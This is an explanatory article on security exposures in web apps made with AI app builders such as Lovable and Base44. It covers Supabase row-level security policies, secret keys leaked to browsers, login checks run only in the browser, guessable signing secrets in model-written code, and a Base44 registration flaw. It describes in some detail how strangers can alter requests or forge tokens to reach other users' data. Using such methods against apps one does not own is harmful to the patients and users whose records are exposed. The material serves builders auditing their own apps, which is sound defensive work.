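# Security exposures found after launch in apps made with AI app builders

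## How apps made by prompting store data, and why a leak goes unnoticed

AI app builders are online services that turn a plain-language request into a working web app. Lovable, Base44, Bolt and Replit are among the best known. The service, or platform, writes the code and usually hosts the app. Its customer, the builder, describes what the app should do, tries it in a preview and publishes it, often without being able to read the code. Programmers call this vibe coding.

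From March 2025 on, researchers found published apps made with AI app builders whose databases, secret keys or web addresses were open to strangers. An app is exposed if strangers could read or change its data or use its keys, even if no one has. A breach occurs when someone obtains or changes the data without permission. An app can be exposed for months without a breach, and its builder may not notice either one because the app keeps working.

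### Who makes these apps

Lovable, a Swedish company, has published the most about its customers. Its report *A first look at the build economy* (2026) says that 80% of the people building on the platform describe their roles as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds of them work outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail, finance and healthcare. In August 2026 Lovable counted more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024, and over 900 million visits a month to the apps. These are all the company's own figures, and The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* notes that nobody has independently audited the June data. Some people in non-technical roles may still know how to program, and some projects may be drafts that never went online.

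Lovable lists customer databases, HR platforms, inventory systems and online shops among the things people build with it, and most of these hold information about people other than the builder. In *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika*, Constantin (2026) reports that Osika, Lovable's chief executive, told a conference that those closest to a problem should build the software for it, and that 55% of Lovable's users have more than 11 years of work experience. Years in marketing or finance help a person specify a good tool, but are little help in judging a database rule.

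### The path of one request

Suppose a physiotherapist asks Lovable for an app in which patients can book appointments and look up the ones they have made. The prompt does not need to mention a database. According to Supabase, the database host that stores data for many Lovable apps and answers requests for it, Lovable works out what the app needs, sets up a Supabase project, creates the tables and writes the security policies. Those policies determine who can read the bookings, and the physiotherapist has not had to think about them.

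Lovable also writes the code that runs in the visitor's browser. Until May 2026 its new apps ran almost entirely there. Hedin (2026), in *Building apps using TanStack Start*, explains that the browser first received a nearly empty page and a script, ran the script, and only then fetched the data. In the booking app, one such fetch goes like this:

1. A patient opens the app and signs in. The script in the browser contains the address of the database and a public key, which every visitor receives.
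2. The script sends the database host a request for the bookings that belong to this patient. The public key goes along with it, and so does a token that proves who has signed in.
3. Supabase assigns the request to a role in the database, "authenticated" for someone who has signed in and "anon" for someone who has not. The database applies whatever rules it has for that role.
4. The matching rows travel back to the browser, and the script draws them as a list of appointments.

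Those rules alone control the browser's access to the database. In an older design that is still widely used, the browser requests the patient's appointments from a server. The server identifies the user, works out which rows that person may see, fetches them with credentials that never reach the browser, and returns only those rows.

In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security firm SentinelOne, compared a server that fetches the data to a postal service that delivers mail to people's houses. He compared direct access to letting everyone wander into the post office while trying to stop them from taking each other's letters. He said of direct access, "You can do it correctly. The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low." He also acknowledged that the server design can use a lot of computing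 resources. When he was chief security officer at Facebook, working out what each user could see and serving it to them used more than anything else.

Supabase, the database host, takes a more favourable view of direct access. *Securing your data* presents it as the usual choice for apps that run in the browser, and as safe so long as every table has access rules that grant no more than the app needs. Both views make safety depend on somebody getting the rules right. Stamos gave a practitioner's judgement of how often that happens, but no figures. Lovable had a practical reason to use a ready-made backend. According to Supabase, Lovable had about ten people at the end of 2024, when its apps first needed a database, file storage and somewhere to run server code.

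Lovable has since moved partway towards the server design. In projects started since 13 May 2026 (22 June for Enterprise customers), a server assembles the pages, and code that needs a secret can run there alongside the rest of the app. The database is still Supabase, and browsers can still reach it directly unless someone closes that route, for instance by switching off the interface that answers them, an option Supabase added in 2025. Lovable warns in its security guidance that outsiders can still call functions that run on the server, so each function has to check who is calling. Older projects keep the browser-only design until their owners ask for an upgrade, which according to Lovable leaves the database untouched. These older projects make up most of what people have built on the platform, since the total had already passed 50 million by June.

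### The public key and the rules behind it

A stranger who opens the browser's developer tools on the booking app can find the public key within a minute or so. This is not a leak. Supabase's *Part Two*, an older tutorial, explains that anyone can read the script and take the key, and that the design allows for this. The key identifies the app that is calling but proves nothing about the person using it. Supabase's *API keys* compares a project's data to a building. The public key hangs on the front door and opens only the lobby, while the secret key is a master key that the owner keeps private.

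Supabase has renamed these keys, which adds to the confusion. It long called the public key "anon" and the secret key "service_role", but it now issues "publishable" and "secret" keys and plans to phase out the old pair by the end of 2026. Under either set of names, a request with the public key reaches only what the access rules allow, while a request with the secret key skips the rules.

Even people who look for such faults have misidentified the cause. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a Lovable-made site that exposed its users' email addresses because it lacked row-level security. Palmer and a colleague at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, found the leak and at first blamed the visible key.

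Row-level security, or RLS, is a feature of Postgres, the database software that Supabase runs. It controls who may read or change each row through rules called policies, which state which role may do what to which rows. Supabase's *Row Level Security* suggests thinking of a policy as a WHERE clause, the part of a database query that narrows down the rows, which Postgres adds to every query automatically. If the booking table has a policy that lets patients read only their own bookings, a patient who requests all bookings gets only their own. In the server design the server does this filtering, but in the browser-only design the policies have to do all of it, on every table that browsers can reach.

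A table without RLS has no such clause, so it is open to any role that holds a grant, the basic permission to use a table. On existing Supabase projects, a new table commonly starts with grants that let both signed-in users and anonymous visitors read, add, change and delete rows. So if Lovable or the builder leaves RLS off the booking table, anyone with the public key can read, change or delete the appointments.

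### Why the preview looks right

The physiotherapist now signs in to the app in the preview and makes two bookings. A friend opens a second account and makes three. The table holds five rows, and the two versions of the database return the following results.

| Request | Correct policies | No row-level security |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's page requests the builder's bookings | 2 rows | 2 rows |
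| The friend's page requests the friend's bookings | 3 rows | 3 rows |
| The friend, signed in, alters the request to cover all bookings | 3 rows | 5 rows |
| A stranger, not signed in, requests all bookings | 0 rows | 5 rows |

The app's own pages send only the kinds of request in the top two lines, which return the same results with or without RLS, so the builder sees the expected two bookings either way. A second test account does not help if the friend using it also goes through the app's pages. Without RLS, only a filter in the browser code separates one patient's list from another's, and Lovable itself tells customers that visitors can inspect, modify or bypass anything there. Palmer made a small change to the request, as in the last line, and got back the whole table of users.

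Builders notice access rules that are too strict because the app stops working. If someone turns on row-level security (RLS) without writing a policy, the database returns nothing to a caller with the public key. The appointment list stays empty, and the builder tells the platform that the app is broken. A policy that is too loose still fills the list, so the builder doesn't complain. Repeated prompting would probably loosen the rules over time, since the only access faults the builder can see come from too little access. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of published apps, is consistent with this. It includes setting aside security obligations in favour of immediate functionality among the causes of vulnerabilities.

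A leak after launch doesn't change how the app looks, either. If a stranger copies the booking table, every row stays in place and patients keep making appointments.

Wrong access rules are the kind of exposure that follows most directly from this design, but researchers also find secret keys in the open and endpoints that need no login. (An endpoint is a web address at which an app or its database answers requests from other programs.) The cloud security company Wiz came across all three in apps made by prompting:

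- Wrong access rules: a company's online game gave away the personal details and IP addresses of its players, because its tables were open to anyone.
- Exposed secret keys: the browser code of one app contained a key to OpenAI's paid service, next to a line that reported the key as "successfully updated and working". Anyone who copies such a key can run up charges on the owner's account. A Supabase secret key in the same place would open the entire database.
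- Endpoints that need no login: internal knowledge bases, and chatbots trained on sensitive data, sat on the public internet and answered whoever found them.

In each case the feature did what its builder had asked for. The OpenAI key did work.

### Evidence that arrives late

People who run prediction systems have long dealt with delayed ground truth, which is reliable evidence of whether an output was correct that arrives long after someone accepted the output. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives examples such as a loan that defaults months after the bank approved it and a fraud that a bank can confirm only once a dispute ends. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) applies the idea to strategic plans written by an AI model, whose quality no one can know when the plans are first scored. An app made by prompting fits the pattern because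 the builder accepts it after looking at the preview, and the evidence about its access rules comes later, when a researcher or a thief sends an altered request.

Bugs in ordinary software can also go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers who train programs to predict defects need to know which past code changes were sound. They usually count a change as clean if no defect is found within a set waiting period, according to *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023). The paper cites measurements by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who found that defects took from one day to more than 11 years to discover, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Where the median is 90 days, a 90-day wait misses half of the defects that are eventually found.

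The app may also change while no one knows whether it is leaking data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with automated risk decisions, warns that conditions are most likely to shift unnoticed during the period without confirmed outcomes. A builder who keeps prompting causes such shifts, so a table that was private in March may be publicly accessible by May.

A bank learns whether a loan was repaid when its term ends, but an open database table can go unnoticed indefinitely because it doesn't disrupt the app. The exposure comes to light only if someone examines the app, so a physiotherapist who has heard of no problem for a year has learned very little about whether the booking table is open. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* distinguishes results that are merely out of date from results that are biased. They are biased if which cases get an answer depends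 on the answer or on the system's own decisions. Results for apps are probably biased, since a researcher who finds an open database has something to report and one who finds a closed database usually moves on.

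## Checking the access rules on each database table

The physiotherapist can send that altered request before a researcher or a thief does. Builders can sign in to their own apps with test accounts, request rows those accounts should not get, and check whether the database returns them. It is best to do this on a copy of the app filled with invented patients, because some tests try to change and delete records.

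### Grants, roles and policies

Before a request accesses a table, Postgres checks the role's grants and then the table's policies, as Supabase explains. A role needs a separate grant for each operation, including select (read), insert (add), update and delete. If the grant is missing, Postgres returns an error without checking the policies.

Besides the roles for visitors (anon) and signed-in users (authenticated), Supabase has a "service_role" for server code that holds the secret key. Supabase also lets an app admit guests as "anonymous users", who get the authenticated role, not anon, despite their name. A rule meant for registered patients therefore admits guests too, unless it also checks for the mark that identifies them as guests.

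New tables have commonly started with broad grants, and adding policies does not remove those grants. Under a change Supabase (2026) announced in April, new tables start without these grants, but existing tables keep theirs.

A policy that lets patients read their own bookings looks like this:

```sql
create policy "Patients read their own bookings"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = patient_id );
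```

The second line names the table and the operation, and the third names the role. The last line is a test that Postgres applies to every row. `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the person making the request, and the `patient_id` column records whose booking it is. Postgres returns the rows that pass and leaves out the rest without reporting an error.

Leaving out parts of a policy makes it broader. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, part of the database's own manual, a policy without a "for" covers all four operations, and a policy without a "to" covers all roles. The following line is therefore much more generous than it looks:

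```sql
create policy "Allow access" on bookings using ( true );
```

Every row passes the test `true`. Anyone whose role holds the grants can now read, add, change and delete bookings, signed in or not.

A table can have several policies. Postgres joins ordinary ones, which it calls permissive, with "or", so a query returns a row if the row passes any one of them. Suppose the appointment list once stayed empty and the platform fixed this by adding a `using ( true )` policy for reading. Later the physiotherapist asks for privacy, and the platform adds the patient-only policy above without deleting the old one. Ana, a patient with two bookings, can still read everyone's bookings. Someone checking the list of policies will find the correct one, but it has no effect on reading.

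PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* shows the same pairing used deliberately, to let everyone read a list of users but change only their own entry. To narrow access, the builder has to remove the loose policy or add one marked "restrictive". A row must pass every restrictive policy and at least one permissive policy, so a table with only restrictive policies returns nothing.

### What each person can read

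Suppose the bookings table has 1,000 rows, of which two belong to Ana and five to Ben, another patient. Every role has the grant to read the table. The table below shows how many rows each person gets when they request all of them.

| Setting | Stranger, not signed in | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| RLS on, no policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLS on, `using ( true )` for all roles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
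| RLS on, patient must match signed-in user | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Restricting `using ( true )` to signed-in users would block the stranger, but Ana and Ben would still get 1,000 rows each. If anyone can register, the stranger can get the same rows by opening an account.

The patient-only policy is right for Ana and Ben, but the physiotherapist, who is not a patient, gets no rows. The clinic needs a second policy that identifies staff by something patients cannot change. Supabase stores two sets of data about each user that a policy can read. Users can edit `user_metadata` but not `app_metadata`. If the staff policy looks for the word "staff" in `user_metadata`, Ana can add it there and read all 1,000 bookings.

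Using `app_metadata` blocks that route. However, the policy reads a copy of this metadata from the user's sign-in token, so a receptionist who has left the clinic keeps access until the token refreshes.

### Having a policy and having the right one

Two of the settings in the table expose every booking, and one of them has RLS switched on. In *CVE-2025-48757*, titled with the fault's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Palmer describes Lovable projects whose policies did not match the builder's idea of who may do what. Palmer notes that Lovable's check at publication could detect that a table lacked RLS, but not necessarily whether the policies were sufficient. Wiz also found overly permissive policies in apps made by prompting.

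Pluto Security, which sells protection for apps of this kind, warns in *CVE-2025–48757* against assuming that "RLS exists so we're safe". Yet the database query it recommends for finding unprotected tables lists only tables with no policies. It would miss a bookings table whose policy is `using ( true )`, which allows access to every row. It would also miss a table with good policies on which someone later switched off RLS, because Postgres keeps the policies but ignores them. The query would list a table with RLS on and no policies, even though browsers can't access any of its rows.

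A better query could catch these cases, but it could not show whether `using ( true )` is a mistake. The policy is correct for a table of opening hours, and Supabase's own guide uses it for public announcements. It could even be correct for bookings, since a tennis club may want all its members to see who has which court. The clinic's table could have the same columns and policy as the club's, but there the policy would expose patients' bookings. Someone who knows the clinic's obligations to its patients has to specify who may read the table.

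An AI model can often guess which data should be private. A column named `patient_id` is a strong hint, and a careful platform would lock such a table by default. Some rules also hold for nearly every app. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* attributes 55.5% of the 1,186 flaws it examined to "hidden security rules", requirements that safe code must meet but the request does not mention. Its examples include scrambling passwords before storing them, which a platform can do without asking anyone. But clinics differ on whether the receptionist may read treatment notes or a patient may cancel on the day, so a model could not work out those rules even with better general knowledge of security.

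### Adding and changing rows

A table can block reads and still allow writes, so writing needs its own policies and tests. The `using` test applies only to existing rows. To cover new bookings, Postgres has a second test, `with check`, which it applies to the row as it would look after the write. A policy for adding rows has only the `with check` test. With `with check ( true )`, Ben could create a booking in Ana's name. With `with check ( auth.uid() = patient_id )`, Postgres rejects that booking.

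Changing a row involves both tests:

```sql
create policy "Patients change their own bookings"
on bookings for update
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = patient_id )
with check ( auth.uid() = patient_id );
```

The `using` line keeps Ben away from Ana's bookings. The `with check` line stops Ben from putting Ana's ID on one of his own bookings. If a policy for changes has no `with check`, PostgreSQL also applies the `using` test to the new version of the row, so the policy above would work the same without its last line.

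That reuse causes trouble when an update is meant to change a value that the policy tests. Suppose patients may change a booking only while its status is "pending", and the policy enforces this with only a `using` test. When Ana cancels, the new version of the row has the status "cancelled", so it fails the reused test and produces an error. A hurried fix is to add `with check ( true )`, which makes the cancel button work but also lets Ana set the status to "confirmed", which only the clinic should do. The proper fix is a `with check` test that requires the new row to belong to Ana and have the status "pending" or "cancelled". The PostgreSQL manual has a similar example, in which users may edit their own account records but may choose only from a fixed list of settings.

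If the bookings table has a `paid` column, the patient-only policy also lets Ana change it from false to true on her own unpaid booking. The row belongs to her before and after the change, so it passes both tests. Supabase's *Column Level Security* explains that this kind of policy lets a row's owner change every column in it.

The clinic's pages have no button for this, but the database accepts Ana's request anyway. She could also add a new booking already marked as paid. Palmer describes mismatches between what an app's pages allow and what its database enforces as a frequent source of vulnerabilities in Lovable apps, and lists changes to payment status among the possible harms.

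Adding `paid = false` to the `with check` test would stop Ana from marking a booking as paid, but it would also stop her from moving the appointment after she has paid, because the new version of the row would still have `paid` set to true. `with check` tests only the new contents of the row and cannot compare them with the old ones, so it cannot require that `paid` stay unchanged.

Grants can get around this because Postgres also allows them on single columns. The builder withdraws the grant to update the whole table and gives signed-in users a grant to update only the appointment time column. Withdrawing the wider grant is essential because revoking access to a single column does nothing while the wider grant is in place. Supabase considers column grants an advanced feature and does not recommend them for most users. One reason is that queries from a role with restricted columns can no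 longer use "all columns" and must name each one, which can break code the platform has already written.

Moving payments into their own table is usually simpler. Patients get a policy that lets them read their own payment records but none that lets them write any, and server code uses the secret key to record a payment once the money has arrived. Palmer recommends separate tables for sensitive and harmless data because row-level security works on whole rows. This applies to reading too. If the physiotherapist's private notes are in a column of the bookings table, Ana can read the notes about her under the patient-only policy.

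### Views, functions and files

The bookings table may now be in order and the bookings still open, because the app can reach the same data by other routes.

A view is a saved query that an app can read as if it were a table. For a calendar page, the platform might create a view that combines each booking with the patient's name. By default, a view runs with its creator's rights. On Supabase, the creator is usually the database's administrator role, which bypasses the policies. A stranger who gets no rows from the bookings table could then get all 1,000 from the calendar view. In Postgres 15 and later, the setting `security_invoker = true` makes a view follow the policies for the person querying it. On older versions, the builder has to revoke the grants on the view or move it to a part of the database that the public interface does not serve.

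Functions are small programs stored in the database, and those marked "security definer" run with their creator's rights. Supabase recommends using one when the policies on two tables depend on each other. For example, if the policy on a table of shared lists looks up the list's members, and the policy on the members table looks up the lists, each policy triggers the other and Postgres stops with an error. An app with any kind of sharing may well have a security definer function.

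Supabase's *Securing your API* points out that row-level security does not apply to functions and that every role can call a new function by default. The data a caller gets depends on how the function is written. Supabase's example returns only the caller's own lists. A carelessly written function might accept any patient's ID and return that patient's bookings, which would let one patient see another's. Supabase advises builders never to put security definer functions where the public interface can reach them, and to give permission to call a function only to the roles that need it.

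Uploaded files have their own access rules. If patients upload referral letters, Supabase stores them in a container called a bucket and controls access through policies on a separate table that lists the files. The policies on the bookings table don't apply to them. If a bucket is public, anyone with a file's address can open the file, whatever the policies, though uploading and deleting still require permission, according to Supabase. A public bucket suits the clinic's logo but not its referral letters. In a private bucket, a policy can limit each letter to the patient who uploaded it. Supabase's *Storage Access Control* warns that a read policy covering a whole bucket can let users list its contents as well as open files they already know of.

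Even correct policies leave a smaller leak. Postgres has to check every row to enforce a rule such as "no two patients may have the same email address". Someone who is allowed to add patient records can therefore learn that an email address belongs to a patient when Postgres rejects it as a duplicate. A clinic may want to prevent this, and the Postgres documentation suggests limiting who can add such rows.

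### The check in order

1. List everything that holds or returns data. That means each table, view, function and bucket, including those from abandoned features. For each table, note whether RLS is on, which grants each role holds and what the policies are.
2. Write down who should be able to do what, in ordinary language. It is best to do this before studying the policies, since it is easy to read a policy and decide that it must be what one wanted.
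3. Try each operation as each kind of user: a stranger, Ana, Ben and a member of staff. Send the requests straight to the database, not through the app's pages.
4. Compare the results with the written list.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, calls the written list an authorization matrix. According to its *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet*, the simplest matrix maps the app's features against its roles, and some apps need a third dimension for the data. The clinic needs all three dimensions because Ana and Ben have the same role and use the same features, and differ only in which rows are theirs. Testing whether one patient can reach another's records also requires two test patients.

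The physiotherapist does not need to write the requests by hand. Some database dashboards let the project's owner run queries as a particular user, and Supabase can run a file of tests that switches between roles and undoes its changes at the end. Its example file for a table in which users manage only their own row contains 14 tests. The platform can write such a file for the bookings table, but the expected results should come from the physiotherapist's list. If the platform got the rule wrong in the policy, it could easily repeat the error in the tests.

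A query under the administrator role does not test the policies, because they do not apply to that role and the query returns all 1,000 rows under every setting. The table also needs to contain bookings before the test, because an empty table returns 0 rows to everyone, whether or not the policies block strangers.

A missing grant or a failed `with check` produces an error, but if the `using` test filters out the row, the request finishes without an error and changes nothing. After Ben tries to change Ana's booking, the tester should therefore sign in as Ana and confirm that the booking is intact. For the same reason, the tester should confirm that changes that should succeed were actually made.

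With a patient-only policy for each of the four operations, the comparison would come out like this:

| Attempt | What the clinic wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads all bookings | Nothing | 0 rows |
| Ana reads all bookings | Ana's own | 2 rows |
| Ben adds a booking in Ana's name | Refusal | Error |
| Ben deletes Ana's booking | Refusal | 0 rows deleted, no error |
| Ana moves an appointment | Success | 1 row changed |
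| Ana marks an unpaid booking as paid | Refusal | 1 row changed |
| The physiotherapist reads all bookings | All of them | 0 rows |

The last two lines are wrong. The physiotherapist would have noticed the empty calendar on the first morning, but the payment fault could have gone unnoticed until someone compared the bookings with the bank account.

Test results hold only until the app changes. OWASP attributes most authorization problems to features that developers add or modify without working out the effect on access, and recommends rerunning the tests for every release. When someone builds by prompting, a one-sentence request can produce a new release. If the physiotherapist asks for a waiting list, the platform may add a table, a view and a function in a few minutes, and each needs an entry in the written list and a new round of tests.

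## Checking for exposed keys and endpoints that need no login

The tests in the last table assume that callers use the public key. A stranger who has the secret key can read all 1,000 bookings, however good the policies are. Functions that run on the app's server often hold secret keys. If a function doesn't check who is calling, strangers can use its keys without seeing them.

### How a secret key reaches the browser

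Suppose the physiotherapist adds a chat assistant that answers patients' questions about their exercises. The assistant uses a paid AI service, which gives the clinic a secret key and bills the clinic for every request made with it. In the setup Wiz recommends for Lovable apps, the key is kept in Supabase's secret store. The browser sends the patient's question to a function on the server, which adds the key, forwards the question to the AI service, and returns only the answer to the browser.

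In the simplest case, the platform exposes a key by writing it into the page's code. A key can also be exposed when programmers store it in a separate settings file, as they usually do, and the source code only refers to it by name. Before publication, a program called a bundler packs the app's scripts into a few files for the browser and replaces some of those names with the real values. Many frameworks use a prefix such as `NEXT_PUBLIC_` to mark the settings that may go to the browser. If a secret key's name has that prefix, the bundler copies the key into a file that every visitor downloads.

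Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, looked for keys in the content that about 10 million websites sent to browsers in September 2025. They found 1,748 that still worked, for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundled files. One site owner told them that a token for an internal server had leaked because someone had mistakenly put "PUBLIC" in front of its name. The study covered the web in general, but apps made by prompting commonly use the same kind of build tools.

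An endpoint can also expose a key when an app fetches its settings as the page opens and the response includes settings that only the server needs. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web assets at one organisation, with its authorisation, and found that 113 of them served working credentials to visitors. The credentials were in scripts, in page source and in the responses to requests that the pages made. A search of a page's source code will not find a key that is only in one of those responses.

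A key can also be in a database table that strangers can read. This happens easily in apps that store a token for each user or let users save their own keys. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network made by prompting, exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses within three days of launching, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The tokens were in a Supabase database without row-level security.

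Some builders try to disguise a key that the browser needs. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes an app whose written instructions told the AI model to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a few places. A third of the exposed keys that Demir and colleagues found were in an encoding that anyone can reverse. Stronger encryption doesn't solve the problem, because the page must be able to decrypt the key to use it. Some of the apps Gorijala examined encrypted their settings but kept the decryption key in the same place.

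### What a stranger can do with a key

Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reports that Palmer's scan of Lovable apps found keys to paid AI services. If a stranger uses the clinic's AI key, the patients' data may be untouched, and the clinic may first notice the problem when the invoice arrives.

To protect the database, Supabase now refuses browser requests that use one of its new secret keys. Supabase presents this block as an improvement on the older "service_role" keys. A page that tries to use a secret key fails in the preview, where the builder can see the problem, but a stranger who copies the key can still use it from other tools.

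Other keys let a stranger act as the app. At the organisation Gorijala studied, 63 of the 113 exposed applications leaked a full set of Microsoft cloud credentials. Anyone with them could sign in as the application and do whatever the organisation allowed it to do. The damage therefore depends on a key's permissions, which its owner may not remember granting. Demir and colleagues found 119 working tokens for GitHub, a service that stores program code. Together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, and some gave access to none.

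Moving the AI key to the server prevents its theft, but strangers may still be able to use it through the server. If the clinic's chat function answers anyone who calls it, a stranger can keep sending it questions, and the clinic pays for the answers. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* (2026) reports that Wake Forest University researchers studied 444 iPhone apps with AI features and found that 282 exposed something a stranger could exploit. Of these, 54 exposed a plain key, 136 exposed a token, and 92 let anyone use the server behind the app without logging in. These apps were not made with app builders, but the clinic's chat assistant has the same design.

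A Supabase server function can be open to callers who haven't signed in even when its built-in check, `verify_jwt`, is on. The check is meant to examine the caller's sign-in token, but for compatibility it also accepts a request that carries only an API key. Every visitor has the public key, so Supabase warns that the check alone does not establish who is calling and that the function's own code must do so.

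### Why deleting the key does not undo the exposure

The physiotherapist can ask the platform to remove the AI key from the published page, but the key will still work until the service that issued it revokes (cancels) it. Anyone who copied the key before then still has it, and a search engine's cache or a web archive may also hold a copy.

Demir and colleagues checked older snapshots of the same sites and found that keys had been public for 12 months on average, so there is usually plenty of time for someone to copy them. Within 14 days of the team writing to the owners, the number of exposed keys on the monitored pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had apparently removed a key from the page without revoking it. Some had reasons not to revoke it, such as using the same key for several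 purposes.

Deleting a key from a page may not remove it permanently. After 172 days, the number of exposed keys on the pages had climbed back to 1,019, an increase Demir and colleagues think was probably accidental. If the wrong setting name is still in the project, the next build can put the key back on the page.

Creating a new key does not revoke the old one. On Supabase, the old "service_role" key works alongside new secret keys until the owner switches it off. Supabase's *Rotating Anon, Service, and JWT Secrets* explains that replacing the key used to sign users' sign-in tokens moves the old one to a list of previously used keys, where it stays valid until the owner revokes it.

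### Secrets that a stranger can guess

A secret is exposed if strangers can guess it, even if it never leaves the server. When an AI model writes an app that needs a password or signing key, it tends to put one of the same few words in the settings file.

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at Invicti, a company that sells security scanners, generated 20,656 web apps with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of the time. The prompts varied the themes and technologies and asked for production-ready code. The word "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the apps, or 5.7%. Each model also repeated certain secrets more than others did, and GPT-5's most common was "supersecretjwt". Ready-made logins recurred too, such as admin@example.com with the password "password". Invicti attributes the repetition to the many examples of these values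 in the models' training data.

The most serious case is exposure of the secret used to sign login tokens. When a user logs in, the server issues a token containing their identity and role, and signs it with the secret. On later requests, the server checks only the signature. Anyone who knows the secret can create a token that gives them the administrator role, and the server will accept it. Invicti did this with one of its generated apps, a restaurant ordering system, and got from a customer's account into the administrator's pages.

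The study does not show how often this happens in apps made on Lovable or Base44. Invicti sent its prompts directly to the models, without an app builder, and left the code unchanged. A platform can replace the model's suggested secret with a random one, and a Lovable app that leaves sign-in to Supabase doesn't need its own signing secret. The count also includes every app in which the word appeared, whether or not it protected anything. The finding matters most for people who take code from a general-purpose AI model and host it themselves.

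Classic flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, were also far less common than Invicti's researcher expected. Automated code scanners reported many serious problems, but when the researcher checked a few dozen of the worst by hand, only a handful were real.

### Logins that only the browser checks

Wiz estimated that one in five organisations building on these platforms had exposed itself to risk. Its research found four recurring faults: open database tables, exposed keys, internal tools without a login, and login checks that run only in the browser.

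The apps Wiz examined checked passwords only in the browser, using a script that every visitor downloads. The script contained the correct password, so anyone who read it could log in. Visitors could also get in without the password, because the script recorded a successful login as a value in the browser's storage, where visitors can write that value themselves. This kind of check looks convincing because a wrong password brings up an error and the right one opens the app.

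Suppose the physiotherapist asks for a password on the staff calendar and the platform builds it this way. When the builder tests a wrong password, the page rejects it, so the login appears to work. But the database doesn't check the password. The calendar's requests carry the public key and no sign-in token, so Postgres treats them as anonymous. The calendar can show bookings only if the policies let anonymous users read them. An intruder can then skip the password page and request the bookings directly from the database.

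The fix is to have a server control access. The page sends the password to a sign-in service such as Supabase's, which checks it and issues a token. The policies or server functions then check that token on every request. Wiz says it worked with Lovable to change the standing instructions for Lovable's AI model so that the model treats secrets in page code as a security risk. Such a change affects only code the model writes afterward, so it doesn't fix apps already online.

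A login that runs on a server can still be incomplete. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* mentions one that looked up the user's email address and let the person in without checking a password. The code contained a note to add that check later.

### Internal tools on the public internet

Many apps made by prompting are meant for a few colleagues, but Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* states that published apps are public by default. The physiotherapist might publish a page for planning staff holidays, send the address only to the two receptionists and wrongly assume that the page is private. The builder can add a login page, and customers on the Business and Enterprise plans can limit an app to members of their workspace.

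Keeping an app's address secret offers little protection. Wiz searched for "lovable.app" addresses and other traces the platform leaves in its pages, and found many apps that their makers had never meant to be public, including mock-up websites filled with real data. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, described the same problem on several platforms in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and Google and other search engines had listed many of the apps.

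Unlike a faulty policy, this fault can occur even when the code is correct. A holiday planner without a login is safe on an office network, but it becomes exposed when the builder publishes it, and the default publishing setting may not match what they intend.

### Base44's registration flaw

An app with the most private setting available can still be open if the platform doesn't enforce that setting. In July 2025 Wiz found such a flaw in Base44, a platform that the website company Wix had recently bought.

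Base44 offered three levels of access. Two let anyone sign up for an account, including one that was labelled private. Only the third restricted the app to invited people, who had to log in through their employer's single sign-on (SSO), which gives staff one login for all their work applications. Companies used this level for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel work.

Wiz found that two of Base44's own endpoints, one for registering a new user and one for confirming the user's email address, did not check which level an app was on. They required only the app's identifier, which was visible in the web address of every Base44 app. Wiz's researchers used an identifier to create a confirmed account for an app meant only for invited staff, and then logged in.

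Like Supabase's public key, the identifier shows only which app a request concerns. Base44 mistakenly accepted it as proof that the sender had been invited.

A builder who inspected the affected app would have found its settings correct and its login page in place. The flaw was in endpoints that all Base44 apps shared and the platform's public documentation did not mention, and builders could not have fixed it themselves. Wiz reported it on 9 July, confirmed the next day that outsiders could no longer register, and published its account on 29 July. The fix applied to every app at once, so customers did not have to do anything to get it. Wix said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, but Wiz suggested that customers check their apps' records for unfamiliar visitors and registrations.

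### An access check written backwards

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, examined an education app that Lovable hosted and had featured on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. He found 16 flaws, six of them critical. The worst was in the server code that decided whether to answer a request. Its logic amounted to "if you're a logged-in user, deny access", as Khan put it in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, and it gave full access to people who had not logged in.

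According to The Next Web, the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, some from UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Minors were probably among the users. TechRadar reports that a stranger could also delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk email and access the grades of submitted work. Its article describes only flaws in the app, although the headline uses the word "malware". Neither outlet reports that anyone other than Khan had used the flaws.

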